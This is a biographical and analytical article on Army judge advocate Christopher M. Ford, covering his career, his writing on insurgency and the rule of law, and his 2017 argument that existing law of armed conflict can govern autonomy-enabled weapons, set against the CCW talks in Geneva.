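# Christopher M. Ford, US Army Judge Advocate and Military Law Scholar

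## Who Ford is and his Army career before the Naval War College

Christopher M. Ford is a United States Army lawyer and a writer on the law of war. He entered active duty in 2003, later taught at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and by March 2025 was a colonel and the senior lawyer of Army Futures Command. He is of interest outside the Army mainly for *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), a roughly sixty-five-page article in the *South Carolina Law Review*. In it he argued that existing law can govern most weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Academics, campaigners and diplomats have written much of the literature on that question, but Ford came to it after more than a decade as a military lawyer, much of it spent advising commanders.

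### The other Christopher Ford

Another Christopher Ford has also written about autonomous weapons, and catalogues and search engines can easily list the two as one person. Christopher Ashley Ford was assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation from January 2018 to January 2021, according to New Paradigms Forum's *About Professor Ford*. In April 2020 the State Department published his paper on "killer robots", *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He doubted that anyone could define these weapons well enough to ban them and favored relying on existing law and legal reviews of new weapons, a position close to the Army lawyer's. Both men also have Navy connections. Christopher A. Ford was an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve from 1994 to 2011, and the Army's Ford taught at the Naval War College, though he was never a naval officer.

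The quickest way to tell the two Fords apart is by middle initial, where the publisher has printed it. Education is a more reliable guide. Missouri State University's *Dr. Christopher A. Ford* lists degrees from Harvard, Oxford and Yale, while the Army's Ford studied at Furman University and the University of South Carolina. They also use different terms. The diplomat wrote of "LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems) in a paper that set out American policy, while the Army lawyer preferred "Autonomy Enabled Weapons" and noted that his views were his own and not those of the Department of Defense.

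### Judge advocates and the law they apply

A judge advocate is a military officer who practises law for the armed forces. Army judge advocates belong to the Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps. They prosecute and defend soldiers at courts-martial, help them with wills and leases, advise on regulations and investigations, and tell commanders what the law permits in an operation. A staff judge advocate, the senior military lawyer in a large unit or command, runs its legal office and advises the commander, who makes the decisions.

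In an essay on the profession, William George Eckhardt traces the practice of uniformed lawyers advising American commanders back more than two centuries. A. Edward Major (2012) argued in the Army journal *Military Review* that a lawyer's presence leads a commander to weigh alternatives and outcomes before using force, but he listed the substitution of law for ethics as one of the practice's limitations.

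Army legal job titles can mislead civilians. A short official-style biography, *Chris Ford*, translates several of them, calling the staff judge advocate of Army Futures Command its "General Counsel" and a brigade's lawyer its "Senior Counsel".

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets rules for how war may be fought. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war. Three of its rules matter most for attacks. Distinction requires fighters to aim at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take feasible steps beforehand, such as checking what the target is and choosing a method that spares civilians. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the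 Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

An autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that can select and engage targets without human involvement. Ford took this wording from a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and found close variants in American, British and academic texts. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones such as the Reaper, because a person decides what to strike and when. Critics say that a machine cannot reliably tell a lawful target from a protected person, so using one seems to breach the rule of distinction. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) replied that the critics misread the rule, arguing that it limits where and how a force may use such weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

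### Fort Hood and Baghdad, 2003 to 2005

Ford earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Furman University in 1999 and a law degree from the University of South Carolina in 2002. *Lt. Col. Chris Ford*, an author biography on the national security law website Just Security, gives the fullest account of his career after law school. He began active duty in January 2003 with the basic course for new judge advocates in Virginia. In March, the month of the invasion of Iraq, he reported to the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas.

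He held three jobs there in about a year, in legal assistance, administrative law and operational law. As a legal assistance attorney, he would have advised soldiers and their families on private matters such as debts, divorces and wills. Administrative law covers investigations, regulations and the limits of a commander's authority, while operational law includes rules of engagement and the treatment of detainees. Ford also served on the staff that planned the division's move to Iraq.

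From March 2004 to March 2005 he served in Baghdad as brigade judge advocate of the division's 5th Brigade Combat Team. Such a brigade has a few thousand soldiers and very few lawyers, so its judge advocate has to handle nearly every legal question, including when soldiers may shoot, whom they may detain and on what evidence, what to pay a family for a wrecked car, and how the unit may spend reconstruction money.

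That year led to *Speak No Evil* (2005), an article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. Ford almost certainly wrote it, since its author note describes a captain with a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division in Baghdad who had degrees from Furman and South Carolina. Very little of the article is about law. Ford wanted to know why Iraqis, most of whom named security as their greatest concern, so rarely reported attacks they witnessed.

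Ford argued that neutrality helps a young insurgency, which only needs people to look away while it moves, rests and recruits, whereas the army fighting it needs the population's active help. He also described how insurgencies grow. A successful attack creates momentum, momentum draws popular support, and that support brings recruits and money for further attacks. He thought an insurgency was most vulnerable as it passed from one phase to the next, and in early 2005 he placed Iraq's between organising itself and open guerrilla war. He thought the cycle might break if even a small part of the population turned against the insurgency at that point.

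The coalition was failing to bring this about, he wrote, because "the stick is not a stick, and the carrot is not a treat." The stick was weak partly because the Iraqi courts were weak. The country's highest criminal court, which heard most cases of attacks on coalition troops, was reluctant to apply the penalties in the code. The carrot was building projects, which commanders tended to send to the most violent districts in the hope of winning them over, and residents could benefit without taking any risk. Ford proposed that the local commander set a threshold of violence, stop every project in any district above it, and tell the residents why.

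The proposal works only if residents can safely act on the incentive. Ford gave some reason to doubt that they could when he remarked in a footnote that the Iraqi police tended to arrest witnesses and people who reported crimes. He relied on opinion polls, Army doctrine and earlier writing on insurgency, and did not compare districts under the two policies. He was also too hopeful in judging that the security situation had stabilised. By 2006, sectarian killing had brought Iraq close to civil war.

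In one passage on the law of armed conflict, Ford observed that coalition troops followed it strictly, and that Iraqis took this to mean the Americans would never use force as Saddam Hussein had. He called this a vulnerability but did not ask for looser rules. He set aside the debate over how the law applied after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and looked for leverage in courts, curfews and construction contracts instead.

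### West Point, 2005 to 2008

Ford went from Baghdad to the US Military Academy at West Point, where he was an assistant professor for three years. From 2006 he was also executive officer of the Department of Law, responsible for keeping it running. The department's officers teach law to cadets, most of whom will command soldiers but never become lawyers. Ford, still a captain, published two more articles while there, and the author notes in both match his career.

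*Of Shoes and Sites*, published in the U.S. Army Combined Arms Center's *Military Review* in 2007, is the first of Ford's articles from these years to focus on technology. Ford concluded that insurgents had gained far more than their opponents from the worldwide spread of communications technology. The title refers to websites and to Che Guevara's advice to fighters in the Congo in 1965 that a guerrilla needs good shoes.

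Ford wrote that mobile phones were cheap and largely anonymous but exposed insurgents to eavesdropping, and he cited the view that the Irish Republican Army and Al-Qaeda had largely given them up for that reason. The internet, together with free and very strong encryption software, solved this problem. Insurgents could also use the internet to get satellite images of coalition bases and reach sympathisers abroad.

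Ford's argument about organisation borrowed an idea from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a group learns by acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing information. In older insurgencies, information was stored largely in the heads of a few leaders. Once it was stored online, the leaders mattered less, and killing one of them achieved less. He gave the hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of Al-Qaeda in Iraq, as an example of a goal that takes enormous resources and may bring only modest benefits. Since nobody could stop the technology from spreading, he advised commanders to disrupt the insurgents' use of it and to widen the population's own access to information. He called some of his own suggestions controversial, such as covertly favouring helpful local news coverage.

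The article shows that Ford was already writing about technology as an Army lawyer, mostly about how it changes the people who use it. It hardly anticipates his later work on autonomous weapons, since the machines it describes carry messages and the only weapons it discusses at length are homemade bombs.

The second West Point article, *The Rule of Law for Commanders*, appeared in the U.S. Army Combined Arms Center's *Military Review* (2008) and is closer to his profession. Ford first had to define "rule of law", and he found that the State Department alone used three definitions while the Army's manual on stability operations had none. He wanted a definition that soldiers could easily understand and that commanders could measure progress against. His version requires a transparent judicial system under which every person and organisation answers equally to published laws. It leaves out human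 rights and democratic principles, which several of the official definitions include, and he accepted some loss of academic accuracy for something a unit could apply. He later had a similar but harder problem defining "autonomous".

Ford's main argument in the article is that commanders have to pursue security and the rule of law together. A 2005 Defense Department directive had made security an immediate goal and the rule of law a long-term one. Ford's chief evidence was the looting of Baghdad in April 2003, when American troops had no orders to intervene and the coalition lost the confidence of many Iraqis because of the disorder. He therefore warned that a commander who gives a clinic contract to a powerful sheikh in return for his support may get the clinic built but weaken respect for the law. He had the same objection to arming local groups to run checkpoints, which he called "gray-market"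 security, because it gives private actors the state's power to use force.

On that last point, his claim was stronger than his evidence supported. He acknowledged that some units had succeeded with the practice in Anbar province and that its long-term effects were unclear, but concluded that such fixes inevitably fail.

### Defence counsel, special forces and war games

Ford then served at Fort Carson, Colorado, as a defence attorney with the Trial Defense Service. Like legal assistance attorneys, its lawyers represent individual soldiers, in this case those facing courts-martial or other disciplinary action. They have their own chain of supervision so that the commander bringing the case has no authority over them.

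In 2010 he completed a master of laws in military law at the Army's law school in Charlottesville, Virginia, specialising in international and operational law. He then spent two years as group judge advocate of the 1st Special Forces Group (Airborne), during which he deployed to the Philippines as legal adviser to the American special operations task force there. The task force trained and advised Philippine troops fighting Islamist armed groups in the south. A lawyer in that position has to deal with the limits on helping a partner's forces at least as much as with the rules for American attacks.

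Ford then held two posts that Just Security does not date. He was deputy staff judge advocate of the 7th Infantry Division at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, second in charge of its legal office. He then moved to Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, as an observer and trainer in the Army's war-gaming programme, which puts the staffs of large headquarters through simulated campaigns. The observers watch the staffs at work and coach them on their mistakes. From there he went to Newport as a military professor at the Naval War College's centre for international law.

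## The Naval War College, the Geneva talks and the problem of defining autonomy

Ford began publishing on autonomous weapons while at the Naval War College's Stockton Center for the Study of International Law in Newport. The centre does legal research, publishes the journal *International Law Studies* and hosts conferences. *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, a paper on new technology and the law of armed conflict, began as a talk at one of them. Ford was a military professor at the centre by April 2016, when a United Nations programme listed him as a speaker from there. Army lawyers at the centre can have other duties too. Just Security's *Durward Johnson* describes a judge advocate who was the centre's associate director for the law of land warfare and also managed the journal.

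Michael Schmitt, who chaired the college's international law department, had already answered Human Rights Watch's call for a ban in *Out of the Loop*, an article written with Jeffrey Thurnher that called the group's report "a scathing critique". A year later the centre's journal published *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) by Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, whom Ford later cited among writers who thought the existing law adequate. Ford came to the same view, which was not new in Newport.

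Ford talked to people who disagreed with him. In the opening note of his 2017 article, he thanked Schmitt and several other legal scholars, as well as Human Rights Watch and Human Rights First. On the technical side, he thanked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Navy's laboratories for autonomous systems, researchers at Lincoln Laboratory and the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling. He also thanked Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons. These acknowledgments show only that the conversations took place, but the engineers' influence is easy to see in the article, which draws on NASA and Air Force research for its account of autonomy.

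### A detour into Syria

Ford also wrote about the law on the use of force in these years. On 8 April 2017, two days after the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield, he and Schmitt published *The Use of Force in Response to Syrian Chemical Attacks* on Just Security. They asked whether the strike had any basis in law. The Syrian government had used the airfield for a chemical attack on Khan Sheikhoun that killed fewer than a hundred people and injured more than 500.

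They quickly rejected most of the possible legal justifications. The Security Council had not authorised force, and Syria had not attacked the United States or anyone it was defending. If Syria had broken an obligation owed to every state, the United States was arguably entitled to take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they did not respond to another state's breach. But they thought countermeasures could not include force, and certainly not force on the scale of 59 missiles.

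That left humanitarian intervention, the disputed right to use force to end mass suffering in another country. Schmitt and Ford saw growing evidence for such a right in NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia and the no-fly zones over Iraq, but they conceded that hardly any state except Britain had claimed it as law. Supporters of the right also tend to think of casualties in the tens of thousands. Schmitt and Ford responded by considering the kind of harm as well as the amount. They wrote that intervention against such a widely condemned weapon was "legitimate, albeit not clearly lawful". They thought a new customary right might be forming, and they urged governments to state their legal reasons openly, because custom develops only when states act from a sense of legal obligation. Washington had not explained the legal basis for the strike, so by that standard it did little to establish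 the right. Schmitt and Ford developed their views at greater length in a law review article the same year, *Assessing US Justifications for Using Force*.

Ford was willing to accept changes to the law through state practice here, but he argued that existing rules were mostly adequate for autonomous weapons.

### Geneva, April 2016

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They held their third informal meeting of experts from 11 to 15 April 2016. The programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Ford on the 13 April panel, which dealt with legal reviews of new weapons and responsibility for what autonomous systems do. Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, was due to speak the day before on how to define such systems.

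The following week Ford and Jenks published an account of the meeting, *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), on Just Security. They found that the debate could still be summed up by the four issues the legal scholar Sarah Knuckey had picked out in 2014 from the first such meeting: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews.

Delegates spent the most time on definitions, though they argued less about how to define autonomy than about whether to try. Some governments wanted at least a clarification so that everyone would be discussing the same thing. Others, along with several campaign groups, expected that seeking agreed wording would slow the talks down. The American opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016), said that no definition was needed yet, but also that existing defensive systems such as Patriot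 and Aegis were not lethal autonomous weapons. This was in effect a partial definition, and it kept American equipment out of the discussion.

Proposals for defining autonomous weapons were far apart, according to the campaigners' newsletter from the meeting. In *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2016) reported that Switzerland wanted to cover any system that takes over, even partly, tasks governed by the law of armed conflict. The British group Article 36 preferred to define the weapons by their lack of meaningful human control. Acheson accused some governments of choosing definitions so futuristic that they would not cover any weapon anyone was planning to build.

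Ford and Jenks reported wide agreement that some human control was necessary, but no agreement on how much or of what quality. Most states used the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it. The British spoke of an "intelligent partnership" in which the human is central and autonomous systems give support. The Americans kept to "appropriate human judgment". Meier's reason was that people shape a weapon's behaviour throughout its design and use, so a test limited to the moment of attack misses much of their role. The meeting's final text used another phrase, "appropriate human involvement".

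Accountability produced less argument, perhaps because most speakers who used the word never explained it. Ten states, including the United States, Israel and South Africa, called for a clear framework. States came closest to consensus on weapons reviews, Ford's subject that week. Fourteen, including Russia, thought reviews were critical to lawful use. China doubted that a country's own review was enough to settle whether a weapon was lawful, and India questioned the benefit of reviews altogether.

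The meeting ended by recommending a formal group of governmental experts, open to all member states, to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Acheson called this mandate unambitious, given that fourteen states already wanted a treaty banning the weapons. Ford and Jenks made a similar point more neutrally, writing that a broad discussion suits learning and a narrow one suits drafting rules, and that this one was very broad. They also recorded a Russian delegate's warning that Russia might leave the consensus if the group became more than a place to talk.

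The next ten years fit that warning fairly well. A review conference created the expert group in December 2016. Abramson (2017), in *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban*, noted that Russia had called formal talks premature but did not block the decision. In December 2021 UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reported that the group could not agree on a way forward even though most states wanted a binding instrument. The most recent review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the United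 States also opposed firmer language. The convention's 128 parties will continue talks until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

### Why the usual definition fails

Ford gave his own answer to the definition problem in the second part of the 2017 article. He used the term "Autonomy Enabled Weapons" (AEWs) because he saw autonomy as a capability that designers build from several technologies and can add to very different weapons. On this view, a lawyer has to assess each system and how a force uses it, because the weapons do not form one class that is lawful or unlawful as a whole. The term also drops the word "lethal". Ford and Jenks had suggested in their Just Security post that the UN Human Rights Council might do the same if it took the subject up again, noting that some people wanted the debate to cover police forces and less-than-lethal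 systems too. In the article, Ford counts anything meant to injure people or damage property as a weapon, whether for attack or defence.

He then questioned the common definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human involvement. To "select" is to choose from a group, but the size of the group seems to matter. Ford asked whether a machine has selected anything if programmers give it two targets and it picks one, and whether the answer would change if there were 500. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy excludes weapons that attack only targets or groups of targets chosen by an operator. Ford replied that this did not resolve the difficulty. An operator may tell a machine to attack threats, using a list that someone programmed months before, and it is still unclear who selected the object it hits.

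"Engage" was easier to define. It could refer to the moment when someone switches the system on, the period when the system is choosing targets, or the moment when it applies force. Ford, like most other writers, used the last meaning.

The hardest phrase to define is "without human involvement", since people program every machine. Ford's example was Aegis, the combat system on American warships, which can identify and attack threats automatically or leave the decision to fire to an operator. In the second mode, Aegis has still picked out the target and supplied everything the operator knows about it. Ford asked whether this person adds any value or is "just pressing a button". This is probably the best question in this part of the article, because it applies whenever a person hurriedly approves a machine's recommendation.

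Many writers try to define autonomy by distinguishing autonomous machines from automatic ones. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, had suggested that automatic systems work in structured settings, as household appliances do, and autonomous ones in open and changing settings. Ford objected that either kind can work in either setting. He found more useful a NASA researcher's distinction between a machine that follows a script, however elaborate, and one that makes its own choices when something unexpected happens. From this he concluded that the difference lies in how predictable the machine's intermediate steps are. A commander may be confident that an autonomous weapon will destroy a tank but have no idea how it will do so.

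### The loop and the four levels

Another popular scheme sorts weapons by the human's relation to a "loop", the machine's cycle of taking in information and acting on it. A human in the loop must take part for the weapon to do its task. A human on the loop watches and can step in, while a human out of the loop has no role once the task begins. Ford mentioned a newer variant, the human "near the loop", such as a unit commander who sees an autonomous supply vehicle going wrong and tells an operator to take over.

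Ford thought the scheme too crude for complicated weapons. A single system may run several loops at once, for navigation, search and firing, with a person involved in only some of them. The labels also give little information about what the person does. He had just used the Aegis operator, who is in the loop by any ordinary reading, to show that being in the loop might mean little.

Ford's own proposal combined a graded scale of automation with the OODA loop. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had worked out such a scale, with ten levels, in 1978. The OODA loop, devised by the American strategist John Boyd, divides decision making into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The Air Force Research Laboratory had already combined the two. Ford simplified the result to four levels and added examples, as follows.

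| Level | Ford's examples | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV: fully automated | None in 2017 | Computer gathers data undirected and informs no one | Computer analyses data with no human input or report | Computer ranks targets and picks time and place, unpredictably | Computer attacks when and where it decides, perhaps unpredictably |
| III: largely automated | Phalanx gun, Patriot in automatic mode, Harpy | Computer gathers data by preset criteria and may inform a human | Computer analyses data by preset criteria, with no human input at the time | Computer ranks targets and picks time and place within preset limits | Computer attacks within preset limits, in a generally predictable way |
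| II: automated in many functions | Paladin howitzer, Abrams tank, cruise missiles, Phoenix missile | Computer gathers data as a human directs | Computer analyses data by preset criteria, with human input at the time | Computer ranks targets, and a human must approve | Computer suggests the attack and carries it out after approval |
| I: little or no automation | M114 howitzer | Human directs and gathers most of the information | Human analyses data with a computer's help | Human ranks targets and picks time and place | Computer executes on command |

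The three guns help explain the scale. Phalanx defends ships against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot, so the crew sets limits beforehand and the gun operates within them on its own. The Paladin is a self-propelled howitzer with computerised fire control, but its crew still has to approve the target. The M114, a towed howitzer of Second World War design, has no onboard computer, so it falls below even the bottom row of the scale, where a computer executes the command.

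The advantage of the table is that a weapon can have a different level in each column. Ford imagined a weapon that is highly autonomous in observing and orienting but not in deciding or acting. His examples do not show this, because he gave each real weapon a single level across the whole row. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, also fits awkwardly at Level III. Ford called targeting at that level predictable, but whoever launches a Harpy may not know which radar it will hit or when. Acheson had cited the Harpy as a sign that lethal autonomous weapons were not far off, and the American delegation had said that Patriot, which Ford also put at Level III, was outside the subject.

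Ford wrote in 2017 that Level IV systems "do not yet exist", but he was not denying that autonomous weapons existed. Phalanx and the Harpy both meet the common definition of an autonomous weapon on a plain reading. Level IV is much narrower, covering only weapons that need no human interaction in any function, report to nobody and choose their targets unpredictably.

Armies now use far more autonomy than they did then. By 2025 some Ukrainian attack drones carried software that could steer them through the last stretch of flight to a target chosen by the pilot, even if the radio link was jammed. In the table, a person decides, as at Level I, and the machine finishes the attack alone, as at Level III. The in, on and out labels fit this mixture badly. At the November 2026 conference, governments that favoured a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle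 East, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. "AI-powered" can cover software that only helps a person find targets. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) said more cautiously that arms with minimal human oversight "may become common on battlefields". Neither report is evidence of a Level IV weapon in service, though much of what is in the field probably belongs at Level III.

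Ford also used the table to narrow the legal debate. He argued that opponents' concerns about autonomous weapons can arise only in the "decide" and "act" columns, and only at Levels III and IV. His Aegis example counts against this claim. If a ship's computer wrongly identifies an airliner as an attacking aircraft, the error occurs while the system is orienting itself, and an operator with no other source of information will probably approve the shot. That weapon would be at Level II on Ford's scale.

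## His 2017 argument that existing law can govern autonomous weapons

Ford wanted lawyers to judge each system and each use separately, so he called it "fundamentally the wrong question" to ask whether autonomous weapons in general can comply with the law. He still argued that existing law is "sufficient" to keep most weapons that employ autonomy within legal bounds. His opening paragraph omits the word "most", and he later limits the claim to weapons that exist or probably will in the near future. Even so, he went a little further than Anderson and colleagues, who thought the existing rules needed adapting and proposed a three-tiered process for regulating the weapons' development, deployment and use.

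Existing law can be "sufficient" in Ford's sense even if autonomous weapons fail to comply with it. If a battlefield is too cluttered for a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians, Ford holds that using it there is illegal. Evidence that the weapons perform poorly therefore cannot refute him. A critic has to show that applying the rules produces no sensible answer in some case, or that nobody can enforce the answer.

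Ford himself described one such case. In *Tadić*, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the law of armed conflict covers fighting inside a country only if the violence is intense enough and the armed group organised enough. Ford agreed with the scholars Sasha Radin and Jason Coats that one fighter with dozens of autonomous weapons might replace hundreds of people. A tiny, loosely organised group could then do as much damage as an army yet fail the test, and the law would arguably not apply. Ford thought the judges had probably never considered this possibility, but he did not count it against his thesis.

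### Telling fighters from civilians

To apply the rule of distinction, a machine first has to recognise soldiers, which Ford thought fairly easy because they have to wear something that sets them apart. Civilians who join the fighting are much harder to recognise. They lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but they often hide what they are doing, and lawyers disagree about how long "such time" lasts. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets this law, includes preparation and travel to and from the attack. The United States treats such people as targets until they have permanently stopped taking part.

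Ford's example was a civilian burying a bomb beside a road. A weapon might carry radar that detects someone digging and a spectrograph that detects explosives, and attack when both give a signal and nobody else is present. If other people are nearby, it could follow the target until they are gone. A programmer can therefore write a test for taking part in hostilities, but this one could easily pick out the wrong person, because a villager or an engineer digging the bomb up might set off the same two sensors.

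Objects raise a similar problem. A tank is a military objective by its nature and a strategic bridge may be one because of its location, and planners can program both in advance. Ford expected more trouble with objects whose status depends on how the enemy is using them or plans to use them. A school's military use is fairly clear when fighters are shooting from it, but much less clear when officers are using it as a headquarters.

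He proposed four ways for commanders to handle such cases:

- **Sophistication:** use a machine good enough to make the judgement with reasonable certainty.
- **Restriction:** limit the weapon's area, time or type of target so that the hard question never comes up.
- **Updates:** send it new information, such as which civilians have joined the fighting.
- **Human involvement:** keep an operator who controls the weapon or watches over it.

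Ford expected most weapons to combine several of these. He also conceded that updates and human involvement might, strictly speaking, make a weapon "something other than autonomous". This does little to weaken his thesis, which covers any weapon that employs autonomy, but it means that only sophistication and restriction can make a weapon lawful if it fights without people. Since Ford doubted that machines could yet make the subtler judgements, such a weapon would have to rely mainly on restriction.

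Doubt about a target is a further difficulty. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if they are unsure. The United States denies that this presumption is customary law, but requires decisions to be made in good faith and based on more than speculation. A programmer could set a weapon to fire only at 100 per cent certainty, but the law requires only reasonable certainty, and Ford acknowledged that it was unclear what that meant mathematically.

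An example from Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, shows why a single accuracy figure cannot settle this. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), he imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it encountered ten armoured vehicles and a hundred school buses, it would target about ten of each, and half its strikes would hit buses. Trumbull would fly it at night, when children are unlikely to be on board, and keep it 500 feet away from schools. This is Ford's restriction applied to a harder case. But flying at night relies on buses keeping to a peacetime timetable, and in a war they may carry evacuees at any hour.

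### Three battalions of tanks

Proportionality requires two estimates, one of the harm to civilians and one of the military advantage. Ford thought computers were well suited to the first, because they can process large amounts of data on blast effects, the strength of buildings and where civilians usually are. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying one bridging vehicle may achieve little, but it achieves a great deal if hundreds of enemy vehicles are about to use it to cross a river. A weapon that loiters for a long time may be using an old estimate.

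Ford took this problem from Marco Sassóli, a law professor in Geneva, who thought a weapon could not apply the rule unless people constantly updated it about military operations and plans. Sassóli did not oppose the technology, and wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that his first feeling was hope, because he had seen human beings commit many violations in war and a robot cannot hate or fear. Ford replied that the updates need not always be constant, since the value of an enemy headquarters, for instance, hardly changes during a battle.

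As an example of a changing battle, Ford imagined three enemy battalions, A, B and C, with 58 tanks each. The commander's main aim is to destroy Battalion A, so a tank there is worth more than one in B or C. A separate autonomous weapon, programmed with these values, attacks each battalion. As tanks are destroyed, each remaining tank becomes more valuable, but the weapon attacking A has no obvious way to get information about losses in B.

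Ford applied his four mechanisms to the problem. If the three weapons were sophisticated enough, they could share their results or observe losses across the battlefield, then recalculate. A restriction could make the weapon return after destroying five tanks, before the values had changed much. Human operators could also send it updates on Battalions B and C, or an operator could supervise it throughout and make the adjustment.

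All four would work in theory, but Ford chose the less dangerous error, in which tanks gain value and the weapon's values are not updated. The weapon would then underrate its targets and allow less risk to civilians than the law permits, which is a military mistake but not a crime. An attack could become unlawful if the advantage falls, for example because the commander switches the main effort to Battalion B or A's crews start abandoning their tanks. A weapon with old values might then kill civilians for a gain that no longer exists. A short mission would still help, but a weapon that only counted destroyed tanks would miss both changes. Sassóli also wanted updates for a more basic purpose, to let the weapon determine what counts as a military objective at all.

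Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to make checks before an attack, take "constant care" to spare civilians, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Ford interpreted these duties as lasting from the weapon's activation until it strikes. On his reading, if a cruise missile sends back video and can abort, its operator has to watch the video. But he saw "nothing legally objectionable" in a weapon doing the checks itself, provided the commander was reasonably certain it would do them properly.

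Other lawyers disagree with him on this point. Trumbull writes that people cannot delegate these duties to machines, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement. The disagreement would matter most if a weapon became better than people at making the assessments. Ford would let a commander rely on such a weapon, but if the law requires a person to make the assessments, the weapon's better record would not be enough to permit this.

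### What counts as control

Ford observed that people who asked for "meaningful human control" seemed unsure whether they were describing existing law or proposing a policy. He found some duty of control in existing law. A weapon is unlawful if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and he read "directed" to mean "controlled". People also need some control to cancel an attack.

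In Ford's view, it makes no legal difference whether human control over a weapon is physical or comes from software. A crew aims a mortar by hand but controls a Phalanx gun through its preset limits. He considered both to be under human control as long as the operator could be reasonably certain how the weapon would behave.

He set two preconditions. The operator needs enough skill, which he illustrated with a RAND Corporation study of Patriot air-defence crews. Soldiers with higher scores on standardised tests lost fewer of the assets they were defending and shot down more hostile aircraft. The weapon also needs an effective interface, so that the operator can make it do what he intends and both work towards the same goal. Ford pointed to airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was directing the aircraft to climb away.

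If both conditions hold, the operator can control when the weapon is active, where it operates and how large its effects are, for example by choosing a 500-pound bomb instead of a 1,000-pound one. The operator makes most of these decisions before an attack, so Ford did not think control required a person to fire the weapon.

Ford wrote that a user cannot control a weapon that is out of communication or too far away, yet he counted a missile as controlled through its programming even if nobody can redirect it after launch. The two statements are compatible only if a weapon still counts as controlled when the interface fails after the operator has set the limits. That is a large allowance for an autonomous weapon, and a weakness in his account. Armed forces want such weapons partly because they can keep working when the enemy jams communications, but jamming would also cut off updates and human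 involvement.

### An airliner shot down in April

Ford considered individual responsibility using a hypothetical weapon designed to attack enemy aircraft. Someone activates it in January, and in April it shoots down a civilian airliner. Ford concluded that this person caused the deaths if the weapon was programmed to destroy the first airliner it met. If it selected the airliner from many possible targets, responsibility for causing them depends on whether the software could tell civilian aircraft from military ones, how accurately, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested the weapon in similar conditions.

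A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The commander in January could not have known about that particular airliner. Without intent, Ford wrote, prosecutors would have to prove gross negligence, meaning conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". He noted that the statute of the International Criminal Court may be stricter, because it uses words such as "willful" and "intentionally" for some of the relevant crimes. A grossly negligent commander might therefore escape conviction in that court.

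Ford thought engineers would be harder to convict because they usually design weapons before a war begins. He cited Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who had found no war crimes judgment against anyone for acts committed before the war started. He thought commanders and planners could be guilty together if they knew a weapon could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in the conditions they faced and used it anyway.

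Ford also considered command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. He suggested that a "subordinate" might be a thing, since courts have accepted a military unit as one. The comparison is weak because a unit consists of people who can commit crimes, and Ford later wrote that a machine is not a subordinate under the Geneva Conventions. In any case, he thought the doctrine would fail once a weapon was so autonomous that it might not obey, because the commander would no longer have effective control.

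This comes close to the objection in Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which argued that such weapons would leave an accountability gap. A robot has no criminal intent and nobody can meaningfully punish it. Its commander may not foresee what it will do, or may be unable to stop it in time. Ford's best reply is that a commander who has been told that a weapon cannot reliably distinguish civilians has no excuse for using it as if it could. That covers the reckless commander but not one who reasonably trusted a weapon that then failed. The law does not punish honest mistakes with artillery either. One reason to treat autonomous weapons differently is that a single software error could recur across hundreds of them, with no one person grossly at fault.

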